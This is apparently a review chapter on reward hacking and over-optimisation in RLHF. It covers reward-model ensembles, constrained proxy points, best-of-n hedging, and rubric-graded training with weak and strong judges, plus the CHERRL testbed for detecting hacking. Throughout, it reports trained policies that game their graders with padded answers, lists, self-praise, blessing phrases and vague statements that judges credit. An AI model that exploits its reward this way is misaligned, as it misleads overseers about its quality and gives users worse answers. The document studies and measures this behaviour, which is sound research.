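*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-model design with openly available models, but replaced the single proxy with an ensemble of several. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. Most ensembles consisted of five proxies with 44 million parameters each. The five learned from the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

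The team ran the experiment once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels reversed at random to imitate disagreement between labellers. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a variance penalty.

In best-of-n sampling, with n up to 12,500, all three rules beat a single proxy, with final gold scores about 30% higher when the labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Averaging the proxies still led to over-optimisation with noisy labels, but taking the minimum and penalising variance showed none with either clean or noisy labels.

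Individual answers improved less than one might expect from these percentages. With noisy labels, the ensemble's answer had a higher gold score than a single proxy's on 57.8% of prompts under the average, 58.3% under the minimum and 58.2% under the variance penalty. No improvement would give 50%, so the gain was modest, and it was almost the same under all three rules.

The rule mattered more in reinforcement learning. With 7-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, policies trained on the average beat policies trained on a single proxy only 50.8% of the time, compared with 59.0% for policies trained with the variance penalty. Coste and colleagues also found that, with noisy labels, the variance across the five proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy trained on the average, but only by about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. The policy trained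 on the average had moved towards outputs that some of the proxies overrated.

Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation in reinforcement learning but didn't stop it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2 to stop it, which reduced quality considerably. In a longer run of 10,000 steps, the ensembles with the small penalty remained stable.

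Four or five proxies did better than three, with little difference between four and five. Coste and colleagues also found that a proxy's loss on held-out comparisons did not predict its robustness. The proxy with the highest loss was not over-optimised, while some with lower losses were. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal losses are equally robust. If loss predicts robustness poorly, a developer can't easily identify a robust proxy in advance, which is a practical reason to use several.

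### Proxies with different pretraining

All five proxies in each of Coste's ensembles started from the same pretrained language model, so they may have shared errors that came from it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this by pretraining five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five versions differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial weights and their sample of pretraining text. The team then trained each version five times on each task, producing 25 approval models per task and size.

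This let them compare two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a pretraining ensemble, each member comes from a different pretrained model. In a fine-tuning ensemble, the members share one pretrained model and differ only in the random seed used for fine-tuning.

The experiments used three tasks. Summarising Reddit posts and continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant both used comparisons made by people. The third task was writing news summaries that agreed with their source, which were scored by models trained to judge whether one text follows from another. A larger T5 model, trained on the same data as the proxies, judged the results.

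The 25 approval models were almost equally accurate on ordinary examples. The 3-billion-parameter models chose the better Reddit summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they disagreed much more about outputs selected by optimisation. When two models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% if they did not.

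A similar comparison shows how easily a related checker can miss a proxy's errors. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.21 points higher on average than single summaries. Models with the same pretraining scored those choices 1.96 points higher, or 89% of the apparent gain, while models with different pretraining scored them only 1.68 points higher, or 76%. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the models in Anthropic's earlier split-data test shared their pretraining, so the test may have understated reward hacking.

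Pretraining ensembles did best in best-of-n. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the chosen answer beat one from the starting policy, according to the larger T5 model. The ensembles averaged their members' scores, and n was 64 for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

| Task and proxy size | Single proxy | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
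| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Making the proxies larger often helped as much as combining them. On summaries, five 770-million-parameter models did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model (85.0% and 85.3%), although the five together have more parameters. On dialogue, the five smaller models did slightly better.

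Reinforcement learning pushed the policies much further, and over-optimisation appeared even with pretraining ensembles. The next table shows the average score the larger T5 model gave to Reddit summaries when the proxies had 220 million parameters. Each row reports a separate set of training runs with a different weight on the KL penalty, and higher scores are better.

| KL penalty weight | Single proxy | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
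|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.79 | −0.78 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

As the penalty falls, the scores in all three columns improve and then get worse. The pretraining ensemble can be used with a weaker penalty and loses less when the penalty is too weak, but its scores still peak and then fall. For larger proxies, scores from pretraining ensembles did not fall this way within the range tested.

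### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined how the outputs themselves had changed after reinforcement learning. They found habits that the ensemble and its members had in common:

- In dialogue, about half of the ensemble policy's answers contained lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons did, whether people had preferred them or rejected them.
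- Reddit summaries became twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled in length. People had shown only a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that says less has fewer chances to contradict its source.

The ensemble members all gave these changes higher scores, so combining the scores couldn't prevent the changes. For the news summaries, the two kinds of ensemble performed about equally well, and both were only slightly better than a single proxy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every proxy led the policy to the same simple strategy of writing less.

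They explain the failure by arguing that optimisation moves the policy to outputs where ensembles are worse at detecting uncertainty. Near the boundary between good and bad outputs in the training data, the ensemble members tend to disagree when their predictions are uncertain. As the policy moves away from that boundary and far from the training data, the members may all extrapolate in the same direction.

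### Why the two teams reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles can practically eliminate over-optimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they only reduce it. Coste and colleagues' earlier experiments used the less diverse kind of ensemble, so better ensembles do not explain the difference.

The source of the labels is more important. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model both supplied the labels and defined quality. If the gold model gives long answers higher scores, a proxy that learns to do the same is correct by definition. The remaining errors come from small proxies imitating the gold model imperfectly and from randomly reversed labels. Much of this error differs between ensemble members, so combining them removes a lot of it. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons, which contain weak preferences that all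 the proxies can learn and exaggerate. They also inspected the outputs for specific patterns, which an average score can hide.

The two teams' findings differ less than their conclusions. Coste and colleagues also needed a KL penalty to eliminate over-optimisation in reinforcement learning. The teams may have preferred different rules because they used different proxies. With 44-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, individual proxies make large errors, and a cautious rule protects against them. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the average performed best or nearly best in most cases, but the cautious rules did slightly better with their smaller proxies on Reddit summaries.

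Later work has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several designs, including multiple scoring layers on one shared network, small sets of added weights called LoRA adapters, and averaging the weights of several models into one. It reports that an earlier comparison found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than multiple scoring layers. It also proposes an approval model made by merging the specialised parts, or experts, of a larger network. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the studies they knew of on adapters and weight averaging had tested only members with the same pretraining. These methods save resources partly by giving up diversity in pretraining, the kind that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

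*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a pessimistic approval model against a policy, instead of taking the minimum score from a small ensemble of existing proxies. The policy selects high-scoring answers from several samples, and the approval model learns to give the policy low scores while still predicting the labelled comparisons. Because the model must fit those comparisons, it can't correct a bias that the labels consistently support.

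### What a simulated judge leaves out

Gold-model experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model it learned from, but they can't measure how far the gold model departs from what people want, because they count its mistakes as quality. In the riddle example, the gold model scored "a pothole" higher than "a sponge", so by the gold score the move from 10 samples to 30,000 was an improvement.

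Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. People also approve of things that only look right. The team cites an earlier project in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. A gold model trained on the same approvals would score this as a success, and the curve would show no over-optimisation.

The sample answers that Coste and colleagues published show a related problem. Asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, the policies that used the minimum or the variance penalty all named Seattle–Tacoma, but they put it 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away. The team rightly rated these answers as strong compared with the rambling and repetitive ones from policies that used a single proxy. But an average gold score does not measure how many invented details the answers contain.

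Random label noise is also a poor model of human error. Randomly reversed labels don't favour any particular kind of answer, so more data or more proxies can average out much of their effect. But if a quarter of labellers consistently preferred confident answers, every proxy could learn that preference.

The gold model is also subject to extremal failure, so the far end of the curve depends on how that model extrapolates. Real quality could fall earlier or later than the gold score does.

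The measured amount of reward hacking can depend on the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM-2, a Google language model that had not been trained on the preference data, to reassess the policies trained with their largest proxies. Ensembles still did better than single proxies, but PaLM-2's ratings showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the T5 judge's had. The T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, so it probably shared some of their errors. Neither judge was human, so the study doesn't show how much hacking people would have noticed.

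Even an ideally trained simulated judge would still simplify human judgement. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that an approval model trained almost perfectly with current tools is still at best correlated with how well a chat system performs in use. Simulated judges are most useful for comparing methods under controlled conditions, for example to test whether five proxies are better than one when all imitate the same teacher. The size of a gain in gold score is much weaker evidence of the gain people would see.

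### Holding each proxy at its useful limit

Developers can stop pursuing each proxy once it is no longer useful, instead of merging the proxies into a more reliable score. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call the value at which this happens the proxy point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two proxies for quality. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches the line a person wrote. The intent score measures whether the two lines have the same purpose, such as asking a question. Neither proxy was trained on human preferences. As a stand-in for true quality, the researchers averaged six other automatic measures, three of wording and three of variety. They chose this combination to show over-optimisation for both proxies, and did not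 try to match human judgement. The experiment therefore tests how to control over-optimisation once it occurs, but not how often it occurs with real approval models.

The researchers first looked for the proxy points by training policies on one proxy at a time, without a KL penalty, and recording where true quality peaked. They then fitted a surface that predicts true quality from both scores. This surface peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, which differed from the two separate peaks. The researchers attribute the difference to correlation between the proxies, since raising one score also moves the other. Policies that aimed for the joint peak did better than policies that aimed for the separate peaks, so a limit set for one measure alone may be wrong once training includes a second.

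The next step is to make the policy stop at those points. In simplified form, the training reward is

w₁·(METEOR score) + w₂·(intent score) − log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

The last term is the usual KL penalty. The weights w₁ and w₂ change during training. Each rises while its score is below the proxy point and falls when the score is above it. If the aim is to hit the point exactly, a weight can become negative, and the policy is then rewarded for lowering that score. With an ordinary weighted sum, the weights stay fixed and a higher score on either proxy always increases the reward.

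Moskovitz and colleagues compared five methods:

| Method | Aim during training |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Raise a fixed mixture of both scores, with a KL penalty |
| Fixed-weight target | Reduce the squared distance of each score from its proxy point |
| Floor | Stay close to the starting policy, with each score at or above its proxy point |
| Ceiling | Raise both scores, but neither above its proxy point |
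| Exact target | Stay close to the starting policy, with each score at its proxy point |

The exact target and the floor gave the highest true quality, with the exact target slightly ahead at the end. Under the floor method, the intent score kept drifting above its proxy point, which may explain the difference. Pass marks in general have this weakness, because they don't stop a score from rising after it has passed. The ceiling method did worse than the floor and the exact target, apparently because its training was unstable.

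The comparison with the weighted sum was reasonably fair, because the researchers spent ten runs choosing its weights, the same number they needed to find the proxy points. When they trained for three times as long, the exact-target method remained more stable than the weighted sum, whose weights suited only the original training length. Moving the targets 10% up or down reduced quality, so the proxy points had to be fairly precise.

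All of these methods need measurements of true quality, either to choose the weights or to find the proxy points. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the amount of training by searching for the points within a single run. They train the policy towards one pair of targets, measure true quality there, and use a search algorithm to choose the next pair. In a test with a third proxy, this method beat a tuned weighted sum while using a third as many training steps in total. The added proxy was BLEU, a measure of word overlap that is also one of the six components of their true-quality score, so the test was easier than a real one would be.

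*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the approach to learned approval models, using it as a baseline with one approval model and a gold model. The researchers found the proxy point in several unrestricted runs and used the most conservative value, which gives up some possible gain to allow for variation between runs.

The original method also has a gap in its theory, which guarantees only that the average of the policies produced during training approaches a solution, whereas developers use the last policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses convergence of the last policy when several learned scores must each reach a minimum. Even with a guarantee that training meets these minimums, developers still need evidence about true quality to know where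 to set them.

### Hedging at inference time

Developers who use best-of-n face the same problem when they choose n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study how to choose n and how to rely less on the proxy when n is already large. They call this hedging.

They start by replacing each proxy score with its rank u, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Suppose that true quality at rank u is u − ½u²⁰. Quality then rises with rank up to about the 89th percentile and falls among the answers the proxy likes most. Because the average of u^k under best-of-n is n/(n + k), the expected quality is

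n/(n + 1) − ½·n/(n + 20)

| n | Expected true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 |

The best choice is n = 8. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this value from a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score. It searches for the n at which a slight increase would neither raise nor lower expected quality.

They support this search with a theorem that expected quality either always moves in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point. The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose that answers are good if they rank in the bottom half or between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles, and bad otherwise. The chance of a good answer is 51% at n = 1, 10% at n = 10, 94% at n = 500 and almost zero at n = 100,000, so it has two turning points. The conclusion holds if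 quality rises with rank and then falls, which matches the shape of the average curves in the gold-model experiments. A developer with less regular data should check several values of n rather than rely on finding one turning point.

Sampling can also be made less greedy with soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the proxy score. When λ is zero, every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. The best λ is the one at which proxy rank and true quality are no longer correlated among the answers the method tends to pick. Raising λ improves quality until it reaches that value, then makes quality worse.

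Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples for each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring answer. Its only setting is the average number of samples. For a given average proxy rank, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible. Developers can therefore closely approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, at many penalty strengths, without retraining the policy for each one. The method makes optimisation more efficient but can still over-optimise a flawed proxy.

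The first test of hedging used 60,000 answers to one prompt and a proxy that was right about most of them but ranked the top few per cent in the wrong order. Even when the proxy misranked only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more samples. The second test repeated Coste's design, with 44-million-parameter proxies and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In runs where ordinary best-of-n over-optimised, soft best-of-n reached the peak gold score without the later fall.

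Hedging finds a good stopping point for a given proxy, but the proxy's errors still limit the quality achievable at that point. A better ensemble can raise that limit, and a developer can then hedge on the ensemble's score. In their 2026 survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues likewise advise developers who select among candidate answers to control how strongly the proxy influences the choice, rather than simply search harder.

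The calibration requires true scores, but only once. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language-model judge or from an approval model too expensive for everyday use. If the model chosen shares the proxy's errors, the calibration will lead to too much optimisation. The calibration can also lead to no optimisation. For a proxy that consistently disagreed with the gold score, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy and using the starting policy's answers.

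## Experiments with rubrics graded by judges kept out of training

The gold-model experiments gave each output a single score. A rubric divides the score into separate criteria, so researchers can use judges kept out of training to check whether an answer deserved each point the policy earned for it in training.

### From a rubric to a reward

A formula turns the judge's marks into a reward. In the one that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, criteria with positive weights describe things an answer should contain, and criteria with negative weights describe faults:

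reward = (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / (sizes of all weights)

The table applies it to two invented answers to a question about treating a minor burn.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 | met | not met |
| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | not met | met |
| Says to cover the burn with a clean dressing | 2 | not met | met |
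| Recommends putting butter on the burn | −4 | not met | not met |
| Reward | | 9/14 = 0.64 | 9/14 = 0.64 |

The answers get the same reward, although B leaves out the most important step. Suppose B contains the phrase "treat the burn promptly" and the judge accepts this as advice to cool the burn. This grading error raises B's reward to 1.00. Now suppose B also recommends a useless ointment and runs to three pages. Its reward doesn't change even if the judge makes no mistakes, because the rubric has no criterion for either problem.

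The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined have about 26 criteria per prompt, but one judge grades all of them, usually in a single call. If that judge tends to accept vague statements, it can do so on every criterion, and averaging over more criteria doesn't remove a shared error.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. The medical set had 12,519 training prompts and the science set had 19,806. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

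The team trained the policy four times, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each of two fields. All other settings were the same. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. The team never used the panel's scores in training. The panel used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training judge, so any gap between their scores comes from how the judges grade.

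To measure how much of the policy's progress was false, the team looked at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge marks as met at one checkpoint but did not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel judges reject:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits)

If the training judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 40, and all three panel judges reject criteria worth 10 of that, the rate is 25%. The measure is cautious because a credit that only two panel judges reject doesn't count.

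| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly marked as met before training | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21% | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, the panel found that most of what the policy was newly rewarded for was missing from its responses. With the strong judge, the rate at which the panel rejected new rewards did not trend upward.

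The change in the rate is more informative than its level. The panel credited the untrained policy with about a quarter of the medical rubrics' weight. At the error rates in the table, roughly a third of the weak judge's medical credits and a sixth of the strong judge's would have been wrong before training began. The strong judge's 15–21% is therefore about what ordinary grading error would produce, so it is weak evidence of exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which similarly compares a training judge with a stronger one, likewise points out that a fixed bias in either judge shifts its score curve by a constant, so only a growing gap between the curves indicates hacking.

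The policy made some real improvement even as the rate rose. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. False improvements made up more of the new credit as real ones became scarcer.

Larger policies did no better. With the weak medical judge, the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter policies also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The team trained each configuration only once, so chance may have affected the results.

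A stronger judge may not always matter this much. *QUBRIC* (2026) varied the training judge while keeping the data and settings fixed. Policies trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 235-billion-parameter judge and a leading commercial judge were of comparable quality. The two results are compatible if a judge only needs to reach a certain level of reliability in applying the rubric, and GPT-4o-mini falls below that level.

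### Three kinds of grading failure

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and described in one sentence why the grading had failed. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions.

| Kind of failure | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for two things and the judge accepts one (32.9%), or it asks for several items and the judge accepts fewer |
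| Implied content treated as stated | 34.6% | The judge infers the required claim from context (17.9%), or overlooks a missing reason, contrast or qualification (16.6%) |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The judge accepts anything on the right topic (21.1%), or a related but different concept |

The first kind was the most common even though the grading instructions told judges to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing.

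The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both. These proportions also changed little between medicine and science or during training. If this is right, a better judge makes fewer mistakes of the same kinds, and a policy that has learned to write vaguely relevant sentences could gain reward from both judges. However, the description step used deliberately general language, which may have made the failures look more alike than they were. Two judges can also make the same kinds of error in the same proportions but on different answers.

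*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a closely related failure, "Vacuous Credit", in which a judge gives a general statement the same credit as the specific information or action that the criterion requires. The paper explains that GRPO can reinforce this failure because it rewards answers relative to others in the same group, so a vague answer that gets this credit can match or beat one that does what was asked. If this happens repeatedly, the policy learns to write general statements.

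### Two further checks

The panel's grades might be wrong, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a public benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the answers to 1,000 HealthBench prompts.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
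| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

On this measure, the weak-judge policy peaked at step 200, halfway through training, and then declined, while the strong-judge policy kept nearly all its gains. The team writes that after the peak the weak-judge policy lost 25% of its improvement, but the team's published scores give about 19%. The weak-judge policy still finished well above where it started.

The other check needs no outside judge. The researchers called it the self-internalisation gap, and it asks how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble the ones it would write if it could see the rubric. It takes three steps:

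1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these answers, first with the rubric in its instructions and then without it.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second.

The result is normally negative, because the policy assigns these answers a lower probability without the rubric in its prompt. The result moves towards zero as the policy learns to write that way without the rubric. This is a useful target because the policy does far better when given the rubric. On medical prompts, the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel when given the rubric and 0.25 without it.

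Across the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so a developer relying on it would have had no reason to stop early. Choosing a checkpoint by either measure lost little of the panel's reward, however. In the weak-judge medical runs, including those with larger policies, the loss was at most 0.13% using the gap and 0.45% to 1.81% using the training judge's score.

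Neither check can detect a fault in the rubric. HealthBench is another set of rubrics, and the gap measures how well the policy has learned the rubric it was given, whether or not that rubric is good.

### Preferred with the rubric, rejected without it

To look for faults in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the same three panel models to compare the strong-judge medical policy with the original model, both with and without the rubrics. Without them, the panel saw only the question and the two answers, and rated general qualities from 1 to 7.

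The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. Both methods produced a clear majority verdict on 432 of the 500 prompts. On 304 of those, the judges favoured the trained policy with the rubric and the original without it.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench prompts |
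|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Training made the answers more complete but worse in most other ways. Using the stronger training judge reduced the decline but did not prevent it. When GPT-5.4 alone evaluated all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak training judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

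The contents of the rubrics suggest why. A classifier was used to sort 12,956 criteria. Those that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a warning to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that concerned correctness or things to leave out carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

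The longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims. When the researchers followed individual prompts through training, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but not a higher error rate per claim. These are correlations, as the researchers note, and do not prove that the rubrics' emphasis caused the decline.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted attributes would predict this pattern. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might be bloated, misleading or subtly false, so the policy is penalised little or not at all for those faults. Adding more required facts to the rubric would not change this.

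The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. The instructions for judging without a rubric were not neutral about length, since judges had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. On HealthBench prompts, where answers grew less, judges without a rubric preferred the original on only about 57% of prompts with a clear verdict.

### Missing criteria, or the way they are added up

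If the problem is what the rubric leaves out, the obvious fix is to add it. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Eat Your Precision*, using the same starting model and medical data. They first reproduced the problem with a different training judge, using GPT-5.4 for the evaluation. They then tested several fixes, three of which appear below.

| Training reward | Rubric weight met | Sentences both necessary and correct | Preferred to the original model | Length in characters |
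|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on criteria that forbid something | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Coverage combined with precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Adding two criteria, which required every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct, barely helped. A likely reason is that two criteria among dozens carry little weight, and that the judge gives each criterion a single mark for the whole answer. A policy that writes many needless sentences gains nothing by removing one.

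The last reward works sentence by sentence. A judge decides which sentences contribute something the rubric asks for and which are factually correct, and precision is the share that pass both tests. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision P and coverage C, the share of the rubric's weight that the answer meets:

reward = 2PC / (P + C)

An answer with coverage of 0.8 and precision of 0.2 would get 0.5 from a simple average but only 0.32 from this formula, so a complete answer still scores poorly if it is padded. The policy's coverage fell by about three points, and its answers became much shorter. The comparison slightly favours the method, because it trains for correctness and necessity and the evaluating judge was asked about much the same things.

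*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a policy that misses the decisive point recover the lost points by meeting easy extra criteria. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and scored it on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. One example is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training lowered the model's score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0, while its score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

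The team then kept the wording of the criteria and changed how it combined them. Counting a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall mark raised it to 36.7. Limiting the length of answers raised it only to 27.1. The rule for adding up the criteria therefore accounts for between a third and two-fifths of the loss. The rest remained under every variant, so missing criteria can still explain that part, but not the whole loss.

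Rubric training does not always do harm. In the same experiments, quality on criteria kept out of training fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in writing, where two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained policy. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that gains from a rubric reward remained when measured by two judges that did not see the rubric, one of them from a different model family. Those judges could compare responses with a correct answer, which makes padding easier to recognise.

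### CHERRL and biases added on purpose

In these experiments, nobody knows exactly which of a judge's preferences the policy exploited, or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL to control both. One judge grades the answer by the rubric, which gives the clean score. A second judge looks only for a chosen feature, such as a particular phrase. The policy trains on

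training score = clean score + 0.5·b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The clean score runs from 0 to 1, so the bonus is large. Because the researchers record the two parts separately, they can see when the policy starts to gain from the bonus instead of from better answers.

They trained Qwen3-4B with four added biases, each on two tasks, instruction following (the VerInstruct dataset) and HealthBench. They dated the onset of hacking to the step at which the training score had pulled away from the clean score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. That step depends on the thresholds for these two conditions, so they tried 12 pairs and took the most frequent result.

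Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature occurred in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
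| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | A fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. On IFBench, the benchmark used for the VerInstruct runs, training without a bonus raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3. All six added biases reduced the benefit of training, and four left the policy scoring below the untrained model.

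Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy discovers a bias sooner when the feature already tends to accompany good answers, because training reinforces both together. The table fits this, but it has only six runs, and the follow-up tests fit less well. When the team changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0, the policy discovered the fixed format much later than the particular words, even though the format had a higher odds ratio on HealthBench. They also conclude that a bias, once discovered, spreads more slowly if the feature is hard to produce. When told to use the features, the model succeeded in at least 95% of attempts for three of them but only 66% for the fixed format, the one that spread slowly.

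CHERRL also provides a test for hacking detectors. The team built an agent that reads training logs containing the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores, but neither the clean score nor the bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed and narrows down the step at which the change began. The better of its two versions found hacking in all six runs and dated the onset with an average error of 20 steps. Its largest error was 82 steps, on the fixed format, which spread so gradually that the onset was uncertain by 142 steps. General-purpose coding agents also found the hacking but dated it less accurately, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. Simpler monitors, which looked at a few answers from each of 16 checkpoints one at a time, missed three of the six runs, and giving them the scores did not help.

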